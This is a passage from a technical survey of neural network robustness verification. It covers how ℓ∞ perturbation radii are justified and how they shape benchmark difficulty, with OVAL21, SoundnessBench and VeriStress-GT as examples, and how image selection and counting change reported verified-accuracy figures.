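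For a purely black-and-white image, clipping halves the range over which each pixel can vary. The clipped ball of radius 0.3 is exactly an unclipped ball of radius 0.15 around a slightly grayer image. A proof for the whole ball also covers the clipped region, but a counterexample may fall outside that region because it may contain negative brightness values, which no image file can store. The same network can therefore fail at radius 0.3 in a paper that doesn't clip and pass in one that does, even though both results are correct.

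Papers can fix all of this by stating the units, the exact radius and whether they clip, but deciding which radius to use is harder.

### Distances between classes

One way to justify a radius is to look at the data. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is too large because it allows any picture to turn gray, and similar reasoning gives a smaller upper limit for real data. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each, so no classifier can be both correct and robust at the two images for a radius of D/2 or more. A classifier can therefore be correct and robust on the whole data set only if the radius is less than half the smallest distance between classes.

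Risse and colleagues measured these distances for six data sets, scaling all values to between 0 and 1. The halves in the table follow from their figures.

| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half of that distance | Half, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 |
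| Human activity (phone sensors) | 0.26 | 0.13 | – |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 9 |

Risse and colleagues place the conflict at the full distance between two images, where one can turn into the other, and conclude that a radius of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST but impossible for traffic signs. However, the conflict already arises at half that distance, because the halfway image is then within the radius of both. Under this stricter limit, 0.3 is possible only for MNIST, and 0.1 is possible for every data set except traffic signs. A radius of 8/255 is below the limit for all six data sets, though only just for traffic signs.

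MNIST allows such a large radius because its images are almost black and white. Turning one digit into another nearly always requires flipping at least one pixel from almost black to almost white or the reverse. Photographs, however, can show different things without any pixel differing by much, as when two dark photographs show different signs.

The main objection is that a ceiling does not determine which radius to use. On CIFAR-10, every radius from zero to 34 brightness steps is within the ceiling, including all three customary ones, and the data provide no reason to prefer one of them.

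The ceiling also depends on a single pair of images. Risse and colleagues used samples, including 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adding more images could lower the smallest distance but not raise it. They first removed duplicates and corrupted images, because the same picture appearing twice with different labels would make the ceiling zero. Most images are much farther from any image of another class than the closest pair are from each other, so a radius above the ceiling may still be reasonable for most of the data set.

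Another weakness is that the distances cover only images that somebody collected. Many other images lie within the allowed radius, and some of them might already look like a different class, which only people can judge.

### Human judgment

Adversarial examples attracted attention because people barely notice the change, so it seems natural to base the radius on human perception. But researchers have applied two different standards. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the radius in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues is small enough for the change to be undetectable. In their own footnote on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues require only that people can still read the digit. The second standard allows far larger changes, since a reader can easily see gray speckles on a black background and still recognize a 7.

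Legibility fits the purpose of local robustness better, because the correct answer stays the same as long as people would still give it. If the radius is so large that the true class changes inside the region, a network that keeps its original answer there is wrong, but this counts as a success in verified accuracy.

Researchers have tested networks at radii large enough that the ball around some images contains a real image of another class. The smallest ℓ2 distance that Risse and colleagues found between MNIST digits of different classes is 3.03. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at ℓ2 radii up to and beyond 4.5. They reported quite good accuracy at 4.5, but added that the changes were large enough to confuse even a person.

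Afzal and colleagues looked for the same problem at small ℓ∞ radii. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 random images from each data set, to find out how many of the counterexamples were real errors. In one counterexample, a network classified a slightly altered 0 as a 6, but both the original and the altered image looked like a 6. They call such a counterexample a false positive because a domain expert might accept either answer.

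Thousands of images were too many to inspect by hand, so they used a vote among other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of the classifiers assigned it. For the first MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) were false positives by this standard. For the first CIFAR-10 network, 12 of 615 (2.0%) were. They then checked these two sets by eye and found that the vote had missed many false positives. The corrected counts were 79 of 695 for MNIST (11.4%, though the paper states 12.86%) and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10 (5.7%).

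These false positives are more likely to come from test images that were ambiguous from the start, like the 0 that also resembled a 6, than from a radius of 0.03 being too large. A smaller radius would not make such images any clearer. When the radius rose from 0.03 to 0.05, false positives on the three MNIST networks rose only from 94 to 96, while real errors rose from 1,254 to 1,876. If larger changes were turning digits into other digits, false positives should have risen more.

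Afzal and colleagues' proposed remedy also keeps the radius unchanged. It allows any answer that the voting classifiers accept for the original image, so the verifier searches only for other answers. On the first MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%, and the number of proven images rose from 294 to 307.

Human judgment can therefore rule out some radii, but using it to set a specific value would take systematic experiments with people. The result would depend on the pictures and on whether the experiment asked for changes that people cannot see or changes that leave the picture legible. The method has no obvious equivalent for data that people do not read by eye, such as phone sensor recordings. Wong and colleagues called describing which changes a network "should" withstand one of the major challenges for the field.

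### Sensor noise and operating limits

A third way to justify a radius is to base it on the system in which the network will run. In a simple version of this argument, Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit camera discards them. This radius has a clear physical meaning but is tiny. The customary CIFAR-10 radii are two to eight times as large, and 0.3 is 76.5 times as large.

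Other systems have larger errors. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated drone, modeled on a gliding seed, that steers by shifting its center of mass. A small network computes how far to shift it from six inputs, including the drone's position and pitch angle. The pitch angle runs from −0.93 to −0.07 but the horizontal position runs from 0.48 to 41.7, so the researchers rescaled every input to lie between 0 and 1 before applying a single radius.

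A radius of 0.01 then allows the angle to change by 0.0086 and the position by 0.41, in their original units. Whether that is a sensible combination depends on the sensors. Suppose the angle sensor is accurate to within 0.02 and the position sensor to within 0.1. Dividing by the ranges gives:

- angle: 0.02 / 0.86 ≈ 0.023
- position: 0.1 / 41.22 ≈ 0.0024

A single radius of 0.023 would cover both errors, but it would require the controller to withstand position errors almost ten times as large as any that occur. A box with a different width for each input is a better region. Most verifiers can handle such a box easily, but a paper could no longer quote a single radius for it.

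Kessler and colleagues tried four radii from 0.00001 to 0.01, which they did not derive from sensor errors. At each radius ε, they checked whether the output stayed within a tolerance of L/ε, where L is a constant. With L = 0.0001, the robustly trained controller passed at 99.7% of the data points at a radius of 0.001 and at 13.6% at 0.01. Part of this drop comes from the tolerance, which is ten times stricter at the larger radius. An engineer judging whether the controller was good enough would still need to know the sensor errors to decide which result applied.

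Medical applications show a similar gap. Baninajjar and colleagues verified networks that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings and irregular heartbeats in heart recordings, and noted that a missed seizure can be fatal. Their largest radii were 0.01 for the brain recordings and 0.2 for the heart recordings. They say the range depended on how robust each network was. This is a practical way to get informative results, but it cannot show that a network is robust enough for patients, because a weaker network would have been tested at smaller radii.

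An ℓ∞ radius can be an awkward summary of noise, even when the noise has been measured well. Noise often has no strict maximum, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. Suppose the noise in each of the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image is independent and normally distributed. A radius of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of single values, but all 3,072 values stay within it in only about one image in 4,000. Covering 99% of images requires a radius of about 4.65 standard deviations. The resulting box also contains images in which thousands of errors combine in the most harmful way, which random noise practically never produces. With only six inputs the problem is mild, since three standard deviations cover all six in 98% of cases.

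This approach still gives the best reasons for a particular radius, because someone can measure the errors and check the result. But the radius applies only to the device measured, so a different camera or a noisier position sensor needs a different one. Sensor noise also doesn't limit an attacker who alters the image file.

### Could one value serve everyone?

Of the customary values, 8/255 is the strongest candidate for a universal radius because it lies below the class-distance ceiling for all six data sets. Every smaller radius, including 2/255, also lies below that ceiling, so choosing among them requires a further reason, from human judgment or from an application. Different users have different reasons and so arrive at different values. For example, rounding in an 8-bit camera justifies a radius of about one brightness step, and the legibility of MNIST digits justifies a radius of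 more than sixty.

There is therefore no agreed reason to choose one particular radius, so the argument against a standard benchmark is correct on this point. This is a real difficulty for ranking networks, but it matters less for ranking verifiers, which can be compared at a radius that has no meaning outside the benchmark.

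## How the radius makes problems easy or hard, and benchmarks built to control it

Even when a radius is used only to compare verifiers, its size matters. If it is too small, every verifier proves robustness, and if it is too large, every verifier finds a counterexample, so only intermediate radii can show how the verifiers differ.

### Why difficulty depends on the radius

The effect starts in the first layer. Suppose a ReLU unit there has the input w·x + b. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, that input covers the range

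w·x₀ + b ± ε‖w‖₁

The unit is stable while the whole range lies on one side of zero, and becomes unstable when ε exceeds |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖₁. Each unit in the layer has its own threshold, so more units become unstable as the radius grows.

Each unstable unit also adds a larger error. If its input can lie anywhere between −r and r, the lowest straight line above the ReLU on that range is z/2 + r/2. At z = 0 the unit outputs zero, but the line allows an output of r/2. The next layer starts from bounds that are too wide, so the errors build up with depth.

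Branch-and-bound can remove these errors, because a network is a single linear function once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU unit, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains. But each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so the work also grows with the radius.

Above the critical radius, increasing the radius usually makes problems easier. When the radius is only slightly above critical, counterexamples may occupy a tiny part of the region, where an attack can miss them. At larger radii they usually become easy to find, and a verifier can stop once it finds one. The hardest instances therefore tend to have radii close to the critical radius, on either side of it.

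### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show this. Its margin is

m(x) = 1 − max(x − 0.2, 0) − max(−x − 0.2, 0)

and the input x may move by up to ε from 0. As long as ε is at most 0.2, both units stay off and the margin is 1. Above 0.2 both are unstable, and each can output at most ε − 0.2. Interval bounds subtract both of these maximums:

m(x) ≥ 1 − 2(ε − 0.2) = 1.4 − 2ε

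In fact the two units are never on together, because one needs x above 0.2 and the other needs x below −0.2. The true minimum, at either end of the region, is therefore

1 − (ε − 0.2) = 1.2 − ε

Linear bounds give exactly this value. Each unit's input ranges from −ε − 0.2 to ε − 0.2, and the upper line over that range has slope s = (ε − 0.2)/(2ε). The two lines are s(x + ε) and s(−x + ε). When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the sum is 2εs = ε − 0.2.

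| Radius | Interval bound | Linear bound and true minimum | Result with intervals | Result with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | proven | proven |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | unknown | proven |
| 1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | counterexample | counterexample |

The last row assumes that both verifiers also run an attack, which would find the counterexample at x = 1.3. Interval bounds prove robustness for radii below 0.7, and the network is robust for radii below 1.2. A benchmark can separate the two methods only if its radius is between 0.7 and 1.2.

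A complete verifier could still solve the middle problem with intervals. If it splits the region at x = 0, only one unit can turn on in each half, and the interval bound rises to 0.2. The methods then differ in running time. Suppose a larger network's margin is the sum of 20 copies of m, each with its own input. Its critical radius is still 1.2, and linear bounds prove robustness at any smaller radius without splitting. With intervals, the verifier has to split some of the inputs at zero, and each split doubles the number of subproblems. It has to split four inputs at a radius of 0.75, which makes 16 subproblems, twelve at 0.9, which makes 4,096, and eighteen at 1.1, which makes 262,144. With a time limit that allows 10,000 subproblems, this verifier would succeed at 0.9 and time out at 1.1.

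### The same effect on real networks

The 2021 edition of the yearly verification competition included two CIFAR-10 networks with residual connections, ResNet-2B and ResNet-4B. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports how both did against an attack and how much CROWN, a simple linear bound method, could prove. The last column is the difference between the other two, in percentage points.

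| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Survived the attack (%) | Proven by CROWN (%) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B, 1/255 | 62.2 | 57.2 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-2B, 2/255 | 54.8 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| ResNet-4B, 1/255 | 69.8 | 23.3 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-4B, 2/255 | 61.4 | 0.2 | 61.2 |

Doubling the radius let the attack succeed on only another 7 to 8% of the images, but it cut the share that CROWN could prove robust by half on the smaller network and to almost nothing on the larger one. The benchmark used a radius of 2/255 for ResNet-2B and 1/255 for ResNet-4B to get a suitable level of difficulty. The radii thus differed because of what verifiers could handle, not because of anything about the images.

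In two other benchmarks from that year, the radius fell outside the useful range. One used radii of 0.012 and 0.024 on three CIFAR-10 networks. The four best verifiers each found 52 or 53 counterexamples, but the only proof was one by α,β-CROWN. The benchmark therefore compared the verifiers' attacks and gave almost no information about their ability to prove robustness. The other, with two MNIST networks, was too easy for the leading verifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 instances and three others solved 58 each.

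Training also affects difficulty, so a problem with a large radius is not always hard. In a test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. It timed out on 6.6% of the images for a CIFAR-10 network with certified training for a radius of 2/255, and on 1.3% for a network of the same type trained for 8/255. But the second network was less accurate, classifying 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the first.

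### OVAL21: a separate radius for each image

Images also differ in their distance from the decision boundary. According to Bak and colleagues, the developers of the verifier OVAL argued that choosing a radius without considering the image may produce problems that every method solves easily or that none can solve within the usual time limit.

Their benchmark, OVAL21, has three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with between 3,172 and 6,756 ReLU units, all robustly trained at a radius of 2/255. For each network they drew ten correctly classified images at random and ran two binary searches per image, over radii from 0 to 16/255:

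- One search looks for the largest radius at which a standard attack fails to find a counterexample. Above that radius the instance is easy, because the attack solves it.
- The other looks for the smallest radius at which linear bounds fail to prove robustness. Below that radius the instance is also easy, because a quick calculation proves it.

The smaller of the two results is the lower limit and the larger is the upper limit. The radius for the instance is then

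ε = ⅓ ε_lower + ⅔ ε_upper

For example, if linear bounds start to fail at 3/255 and the attack starts to succeed at 6/255, the radius is 5/255. For the small network above, with intervals as the simple proof method, the formula gives (0.7 + 2 × 1.2)/3 ≈ 1.03, which is inside the range where the two methods differ.

The design largely worked. In 2021, with a limit of 720 seconds per instance, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 14 of the 30 instances, VeriNet solved 13, ERAN 8, Marabou 6 and nnenum 3. The scores varied much more than on the two benchmarks with poorly chosen radii, and the tools left more than half of the instances for future tools to solve.

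A verifier called NNV received credit for 16 proofs on OVAL21, four more than any other tool, but it lost 200 points for two wrong answers and ended with a negative score. Nobody could say whether the 16 proofs were sound, because nobody knew the right answers. This uncertainty matters most on hard instances, where fewer tools can check each other's results.

### Making problems harder without changing the radius

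An instance's difficulty depends on more than the radius. GDVB, a benchmark generator that Xu, Shriver and colleagues published in 2020, systematically varies properties of the network and the verification problem, such as the number of layers and the input size. The developers of the verifiers NeuralSAT and VeriStable used it to produce sets of hard problems. Such a generator can show the size at which a verifier begins to fail. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) object in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that factors as coarse as architecture and input size do little to explain why a verifier fails. For instance, it may fail on a larger network because its bounds are looser or because it has more cases to search.

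ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites the network in an existing instance so that it has more unstable neurons but computes exactly the same function. The input region and the required output do not change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that the tool was built because many existing instances had become too easy or were too hard to tell modern verifiers apart.

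An identity shows how such a rewrite is possible. For any positive number c and every z,

max(z, 0) = c + max(z − c, 0) − max(c − z, 0) + max(−z, 0)

Suppose z lies between 1 and 3 in the region. The original unit is always on, so its output is exactly z. With c = 2, the rewritten version computes the same output but is harder to verify. It has two unstable units, whose inputs, z − 2 and 2 − z, both range from −1 to 1. (The unit with input −z is always off.) A verifier that bounds each unit separately with straight lines may only be able to prove that the output is at least z/2 + 1/2, which at z = 3 is 2 instead of 3.

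In the competition, ReluSplitter rewrites instances from several sources, including OVAL21 and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. The rewritten instances get three times the time limit of the originals.

This method makes an instance harder without changing its answer, so if someone has proven the original, the answer to the harder version is known too. Raising the radius lacks this advantage because it can turn a robust instance into one with a counterexample. However, nobody would build a network with such redundant units, and a verifier that recognized the pattern could undo it. Troxell and colleagues add that the method varies only one source of difficulty and depends on the original benchmark for its answers.

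### Hidden counterexamples

A benchmark with known answers can catch verifiers that report false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition in which Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a set of vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. No participant found a counterexample for any instance, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

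SoundnessBench plants hidden counterexamples in some of its instances. For each of these instances, it picks a random change close to the edge of the allowed region and a random wrong class, then trains the network toward two conflicting goals. The network must give the wrong class at the planted point, but only by a narrow margin, because a wide one would make the point easy to find. It must also resist attacks everywhere else in the region. Training at first failed to converge because resisting a new attack undid the resistance to earlier ones. To fix this, each training step uses the attacks from the last 300 rounds.

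Afterwards they ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps each, and discarded every instance where these attacks found the planted counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, at ℓ∞ radii of 0.2 and 0.5 on synthetic data. They mixed in ordinary instances so that a developer could not assume every problem has a counterexample.

Any proof reported for one of the 206 instances is certainly wrong. On two networks with average-pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for all ten such instances in one of their two settings. Both compute bounds with the same software library, which probably explains the shared error. Marabou's 2023 version reported false proofs for 29 of 30 instances on three other networks. Its 2024 version and a fourth verifier, PyRAT, reported none, although neither could run on the vision transformers.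 On most of the networks, no verifier reported a false proof.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed with each other, so the error with average pooling could have been taken as confirmation if the test had been agreement between tools. But a benchmark of this kind cannot measure how much a verifier can prove, because a tool that always answered "unknown" would make no false claims.

For that, a benchmark also needs robust instances with known answers. SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark by Edoardo Manino, has both robust and non-robust instances. It starts from 100 random logical formulas, half of which can be made true, and turns each into a small ReLU network. The input region lets every variable range from 0 to 1, and a counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be made true. The difficulty comes from the formula, which has 2 to 100 variables, not from the radius.

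### VeriStress-GT: robust instances with known answers

VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues released in 2026, concentrates on robust instances. They reason that attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly, so proving that no counterexample exists is the harder test. Most of its nine constructions guarantee the answer by a mathematical argument.

One way to control the radius directly is to compute a small network's exact critical radius, then set the instance's radius to a fraction of that value, from 0.5 up to 0.9999. Computing the critical radius means solving an optimization problem that represents each ReLU with an on/off variable. The instance is robust at every such fraction, but at 0.9999 there is almost no room for error in the proof. The drawback is that this hard problem must be solved before the instance can be built. The networks in the study had 50 inputs and two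 hidden layers of at most 100 units each.

Another construction needs no solver and so can grow to any size. It uses pairs of ReLU units with inputs

z₁ = w·x + b₁ and z₂ = −w·x + b₂

with b₁ and b₂ chosen so that z₁ + z₂ always equals a positive constant 2γ. At least one of the two is then at least γ for every x. The correct class gets the larger output of each pair, or the smallest such value if there are several pairs, and every other class gets zero. The network is therefore robust at any radius. Yet if the radius is large enough, both units are unstable, and a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both being off at once. This is the same weakness that made interval bounds fail in the worked example, but with up to 128 pairs.

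Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances with a limit of 600 seconds each, and on 30 OVAL21 instances with a limit of 360 seconds. A dash means the verifier could not process the networks.

| Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired units, proven (of 14) | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Fraction of the exact radius, proven (of 31) | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
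| Polynomial networks, proven (of 22) | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| All nine constructions, proven (of 225) | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 102 |
| All nine constructions, false counterexamples | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| OVAL21, solved (of 30) | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

The order of the verifiers changes from row to row. PyRAT is best on paired units and second to last on OVAL21. NeuralSAT is first near the exact radius, and nnenum is second there but last on OVAL21. So even among robust instances of moderate size, the ranking depends on what makes the instances hard. The totals also combine two abilities, processing an instance and verifying it, because Marabou could not process 57 of the 225 instances and nnenum could not process 77. α,β-CROWN normally relies on graphics processors, but all the tests ran on a server without them, so its results here may understate what it can do.

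Knowing the correct answers also made it possible to find errors in the verifiers. The false counterexamples in the table are claims that a robust network fails, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers made such claims when the radius was 0.999 times the critical radius. In a separate test, with radii slightly above the critical radius, Troxell and colleagues found a bug in one widely used verifier that produced false proofs of robustness. A verifier has to rule out every wrong class, but this one returned only the result for the last class it checked. It therefore reported the network as robust when the last class could not win, even if an earlier one could. The developers have since fixed the bug.

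Some of these answers are less certain than others, however. For the 22 polynomial networks, which use powers instead of ReLU units, the argument requires that the decision boundary never enters the region. Troxell and colleagues checked this by running a numerical search from 50 starting points and keeping the instance if the search found no crossing. Such a search doesn't prove that there is no crossing, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of these instances but not the other six. The exact-radius instances depend on the optimization software, which also rounds, and at 0.9999 of the critical radius a small rounding error could matter.

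The polynomial networks show clearly how difficulty rises with the radius. In each instance, the input lies 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary. At a radius of 0.015, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances of one type, in about eight seconds each. At 0.019 it proved four of five, and at 0.0199 it proved one and reached the 300-second time limit on the other four.

Troxell and colleagues also found that when the margin depended on only a few inputs, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. This makes sense for a verifier that can split the input region, because a few splits on the inputs that matter may make many neurons stable at once. In seven of the OVAL21 instances, the margin's sensitivity was spread over more than 1,000 inputs, and at most two of the five verifiers solved each of them.

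### Does tuning the radius make the comparison unfair?

To place instances in the useful range, a benchmark designer has to run an existing tool, and the result depends on the tool. In the worked example, using linear bounds instead of intervals would put the lower and upper limits both at 1.2, leaving no range to choose from. OVAL21 uses linear bounds for its lower limit, so a verifier that relies on those bounds alone will fail on nearly every instance. This is intentional, since the benchmark is meant to measure what a tool adds to those bounds. But it exaggerates the differences between tools by leaving out the many problems that all the tools would solve.

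Choosing instances by one verifier's failures is riskier. Suppose two verifiers each time out on 10% of all problems, but on different ones. A benchmark of only the problems the first one timed out on would score the first at 0% and the second at 100%, although they are equally good. Challenging Certified Training, a 2026 competition benchmark, has a mild form of this bias. It keeps the usual radii but picks images by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, and α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds on 18 of its 60 instances. A rival that solves some of these 18 can do something α,β-CROWN could not, but it is not necessarily better overall.

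Designers could also favor their own tools, on purpose or by accident. OVAL came first on OVAL21 because it was faster than α,β-CROWN, though it solved no more instances. The overall 2021 results suggest that the advantage was small. Seven of that year's benchmarks came from teams that had also entered a verifier, and the team's own verifier came first on only two of them, OVAL21 and one proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN also came first on the other five. The five best verifiers on OVAL21 were also the five best overall.

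Tuned radii go out of date more slowly than one might expect. Marabou solved 6 of the 30 OVAL21 instances in 2021 and 20 in the 2026 tests, with half the time limit, though on different hardware. No verifier in the 2026 tests came close to solving all 30. A designer can repeat the two searches with stronger tools, but then the radii change and scores from different years are no longer comparable. Radii set as a fraction of the exact critical radius avoid this problem, because the critical radius does not depend on how good current verifiers are. So far this is possible only for small networks.

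The strongest objection is that a tuned radius no longer shows how robust a network is, since more robust networks tend to get larger radii. For each image, the two searches find the largest radius at which a quick proof works and the smallest at which an attack succeeds. The critical radius lies between these limits, but the formula discards this information. A benchmark that published both limits alongside its tuned radius would let readers compare the networks as well as the verifiers.

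## The test set: which images, which networks and what is counted

Two papers can use the same norm and radius and still verify different instances, because they can choose different images and networks. They can also count the results differently. Limited computing time is the reason for most of these choices. With a limit of five minutes per image, verifying all 10,000 MNIST test images could take up to 35 days, while verifying 100 of them would take at most about eight hours.

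### How papers choose images

The simplest rule is to take the first images in the test file, as Le and Cao did with the first 100. Anyone can repeat this choice without a list of images. The first 200 or 1,000 images include the first 100, so studies of different sizes still share some images. The rule is fair only if the order of the images is unrelated to their difficulty.

A random sample avoids that problem, but nobody can repeat it without a list of the images or the random seed. Afzal and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from each data set, and *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) uses 100 random images for each of 79 networks. Samples can also be tiny. Ladner and colleagues describe a traffic-sign benchmark with three random images for each of three networks, which has 45 instances only because each image appears at five radii.

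Many benchmarks also leave out images that the network misclassifies. According to König, the image benchmarks in the 2022 competition did this. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing verifiers, since those images have no correct classification to prove robust. It is a problem for comparing networks, because each network is tested on a different set of images and its misclassifications don't count against it.

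### One run, several percentages

Suppose a verifier runs on 200 images, of which the network classifies 160 correctly. Among those 160, an attack breaks 40, the verifier proves 90 robust, and it times out on 30. A paper could report this run in at least four ways:

| Share reported | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proven, out of all images | 90/200 | 45% |
| Proven, out of correctly classified images | 90/160 | 56% |
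| Proven, out of correctly classified images that survive the attack | 90/120 | 75% |
| Proven or broken, out of correctly classified images | 130/160 | 81% |

Only the first figure is verified accuracy. The third measures the verifier more than the network, because it excludes every image known to fail. The fourth is closest to the competition's scoring, which awards the same points for a counterexample as for a proof.

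The choice of which images to count can reverse a ranking of networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks, one a wider version of the other, on 10,000 TinyImageNet images at a radius of 1/255. The wider network had slightly higher verified accuracy, 28.35% against 27.81%, but α,β-CROWN also timed out on more of its images, 4.01% against 2.36%. Among correctly classified images with no known counterexample, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 87.6% with the wider network and 92.2% with the other.

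### Keeping only the hard images

Some benchmarks remove every image that a quick method can settle. The α,β-CROWN team's ViT benchmark uses CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and two small vision transformers that classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The team discarded images that an attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each could break, and images that a simple linear bound method could prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network and set a limit of 100 seconds per image.

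In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 instances, or 61.5%. Verified accuracy is a different measure and could be much higher or lower. In the 200-image example, suppose a simple method can prove 60 of the 90 robust images. The filter then leaves 60 images, of which the verifier proves 30, a score of 50%. A weaker verifier that proves 75 images instead of 90 would prove only 15 of those 60, or 25%. The score halves, while verified accuracy falls only from 45% to 37.5%.

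That magnification helps tell strong verifiers apart. To convert the score back into verified accuracy, a reader would need the number of images the simple method had proven and the number that remained after filtering, neither of which the benchmark's description includes.

The effect can be large, as in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which deliberately includes many problems on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 problems from which the designer drew the benchmark's instances. In the competition, where the average time limit was shorter, it solved only 63% of those instances.

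Filtering out easy instances particularly disadvantages simple tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that entered in 2026, runs an attack and then two versions of the CROWN bound method. It proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose designers had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 instances. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so slow hardware may also have contributed. On a malware benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

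The ViT filter also makes false proofs hard to detect. Since it removes nearly all instances with counterexamples, a program that always answered "proven" would probably get a perfect score. Marabou's unsound proofs in 2023 were on vision transformers like these. In 2026 a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool found one on this benchmark. ACT also received ten penalties on two other benchmarks, for wrong results or missing counterexamples. Its ViT proofs may still be correct and a real advance, but the penalties are a reason to check them independently.

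The CIFAR-100 benchmark reduces this risk by keeping some instances with counterexamples, about 18% of the total. If a tool claimed to prove every instance robust, its results would quickly contradict those of other tools.

### Sampling error

A percentage from 100 images is only an estimate of the percentage for all images of that kind. If a share p of n randomly chosen images is proven robust, the usual 95% interval is approximately

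p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a result of 60%, this gives:

| Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% ± 9.6 points |
| 200 | 60% ± 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 60% ± 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 60% ± 1.0 point |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images. The formula also assumes that the instances are independent, but the 45 traffic-sign instances are not. An image far from the decision boundary is likely to be robust at several of the five radii, so these instances contain less information than 45 separate images would.

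Verifiers can be compared much more precisely when they run on the same images. Suppose one verifier proves 60 of 100 images and another proves 55. If they used different random samples, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is very weak evidence that one verifier is better. If they used the same images, and the 55 are all among the 60, the margin shrinks to roughly 4 points. Most of the uncertainty in the first case comes from the chance that one sample had easier images than the other, which can't happen when both verifiers use the same images.

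### Networks that are easier or harder to verify

The choice of networks matters at least as much as the choice of images. Extra units and layers give a verifier more unstable neurons and more accumulated error, and layers other than ReLU need their own bounds. The designers gave the ViT networks few layers and attention heads and replaced the usual type of normalization to make verification feasible, so the results may not generalize well to full-size transformers. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks that restrict many values to +1 or −1. No verifier proved any of its instances robust in 2026, although α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

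Width alone can make it unclear which network is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for a CIFAR-10 network and a wider version of it, both with certified training, at a radius of 2/255:

| Network | Correct (%) | Proven (%) | Timed out (%) | Possible range for the robust share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 66.0–72.6 |
| Wider | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 60.3–74.6 |

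The standard network's verified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wider network's. The wider network could still be more robust, because α,β-CROWN left more than twice as many images undecided for it as for the standard network.

Training has a more direct effect. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that adversarial training searches for harmful inputs and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This makes the network harder to attack but does not make its robustness easy to prove. Certified training instead computes a bound on the worst possible error in the region and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The best current methods use interval bounds, even though these are among the loosest available.

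The small network from the previous section shows why this favors some verifiers. At a radius of 1, linear bounds proved it robust, but intervals gave 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, where 0.8 is the most that either of its two ReLU units can output. Training with interval bounds would penalize the −0.6. One way to raise it is to multiply both outputs by 0.6, which gives

1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.04

After retraining, interval bounds prove robustness at this radius, as linear bounds already did. A benchmark therefore separates the two methods only if it uses the original network. On networks like the retrained one, a verifier with tight but slow bounds gains little from the tightness and may lose to a faster verifier with looser bounds.

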